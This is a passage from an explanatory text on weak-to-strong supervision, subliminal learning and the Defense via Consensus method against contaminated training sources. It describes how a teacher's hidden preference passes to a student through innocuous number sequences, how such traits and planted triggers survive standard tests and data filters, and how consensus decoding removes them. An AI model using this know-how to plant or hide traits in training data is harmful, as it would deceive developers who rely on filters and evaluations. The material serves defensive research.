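If the student can represent the truth exactly, $f_\perp$ is zero and the student's improvement equals $\|e_\perp\|^2$, the size of its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a more general inequality from Charikar and colleagues:

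$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\le\text{Error}_{\text{supervisor}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon)$$

Misfit is the disagreement between the two models, and ε here is a remainder, not the contamination rate. The inequality typically relies on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Without that assumption, disagreement does not guarantee that the student is better than its supervisor. In the first row of the table, the student differs from its supervisor and is worse.

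Factors other than a limited range of functions can stop a student from copying errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists stronger regularisation and early stopping among them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training the student for too long, and concludes that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can achieve.

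The supervisor and the examples it labels can also share a bias, for instance if both come from data in which one demographic group is rare. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses how the average errors of the supervisor and student depend on the minority's share of each data set. It proposes retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This also selects examples by fit, and it requires the student to be right where it is confident. A model that had learned only the majority's rule in the hospital example would not meet that requirement.

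### Traits passed on through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Developers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. Its output never mentions cats, but when developers fine-tune a student model on the numbers, the student sometimes starts to express a love of cats.

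The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in smaller open models. It seems to depend on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o. This also suggests that the numbers did not contain a hint about the animal that any model could read, since a student from another family should have picked it up too.

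A rough calculation shows why a shared base model could matter. Suppose that a model's output on an input x is $\phi(x)\cdot\theta$, that both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and that the instruction affects the teacher like a small change Δ in its weights. One training step with squared loss on the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_x \phi(x)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\Delta\big)$$

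The component of this change along Δ is proportional to $\sum_x(\phi(x)\cdot\Delta)^2$, which cannot be negative. A small step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about, and the student may also acquire the teacher's trait. If the student and teacher have different base models, their weights have different meanings and the argument does not apply.

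Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

Subliminal learning affects one narrow behaviour rather than average error. A student could match any other model on a standard test and still have the unwanted preference, just as testing on clean pictures does not reveal a planted trigger. Loss is also a weak signal for trimming, because each sequence is an ordinary answer to its prompt. Draganov and colleagues found that such effects could survive the data filters they tested, across several model families.

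### Agreement among several teachers

If the false examples do not stand out, a developer can instead compare what separate data sets teach. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that the developer has several data sets for the same task and knows which source supplied each one. Sources should agree on the intended skill but differ in their unwanted side effects. The method has three steps:

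1. Fine-tune a separate teacher on each data set, starting from the same base model.
2. Write new answers to all the training prompts, choosing each next word (strictly, each token) by a rule that requires the teachers to agree.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

They compare two rules. The minimum rule gives each word the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The base-relative rule starts from the base model's probabilities and changes a word's probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction, using the smallest of those moves. Both rules then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

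Suppose the base model and teacher B both give "panda" a probability of 5 per cent and "cat" and "dog" 47.5 per cent each. Teacher A, whose data contained a hidden preference, gives "panda" 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. Averaging the teachers gives "panda" 32.5 per cent. The minimum rule gives it 5/45, or about 11 per cent, and the base-relative rule returns it to 5 per cent.

Narang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the first two tests below, the wanted behaviour was ending each answer with a joke. In the third, it was recognising the purpose of a user's request.

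| Unwanted behaviour | Sources | Wanted behaviour in the final student | Unwanted behaviour in the final student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible word at the start of each answer | 2 | 94.1% of answers | 0 of 320 answers |
| A hidden preference for pandas or eagles | 2 | 86.2% of answers | 0.55 percentage points above the base model, both animals combined |
| Harmful medical advice | 4 | 86.4–87.5% accuracy (base model 65.8%) | 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

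The accuracy in the last row is an average over 360 requests, while the other figures measure narrow behaviours. The medical result held even when three of the four teachers had trained on harmful advice, because the base-relative rule blocks a change if even one teacher disagrees. The medical sample was small, with 80 answers per model. Training one model on all the data, or averaging the teachers' fine-tuned weights, kept more of the unwanted behaviour.

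Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When only three of four teachers taught the joke, the unanimous minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while a rule that needed only three teachers to agree produced 104. But the looser rule also let harmful advice back in. It gave 1 bad answer out of 80 with one harmful teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

The method can work even when some sources corrupt everything they supply, provided that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. Voting among models trained on parts of one data set, by contrast, can withstand only a limited number of false examples. Narang and colleagues built their sources to meet the method's condition, and in the medical test the teachers on each side used the same data with different random seeds. The results therefore do not show that independently collected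 data sets would differ enough to meet it. One supplier posing as several could create false agreement, and nobody has yet tested the method against suppliers who adapt their data to it. Honest suppliers could also break the condition by generating their data with the same model, since any hidden trait would then recur in every source.
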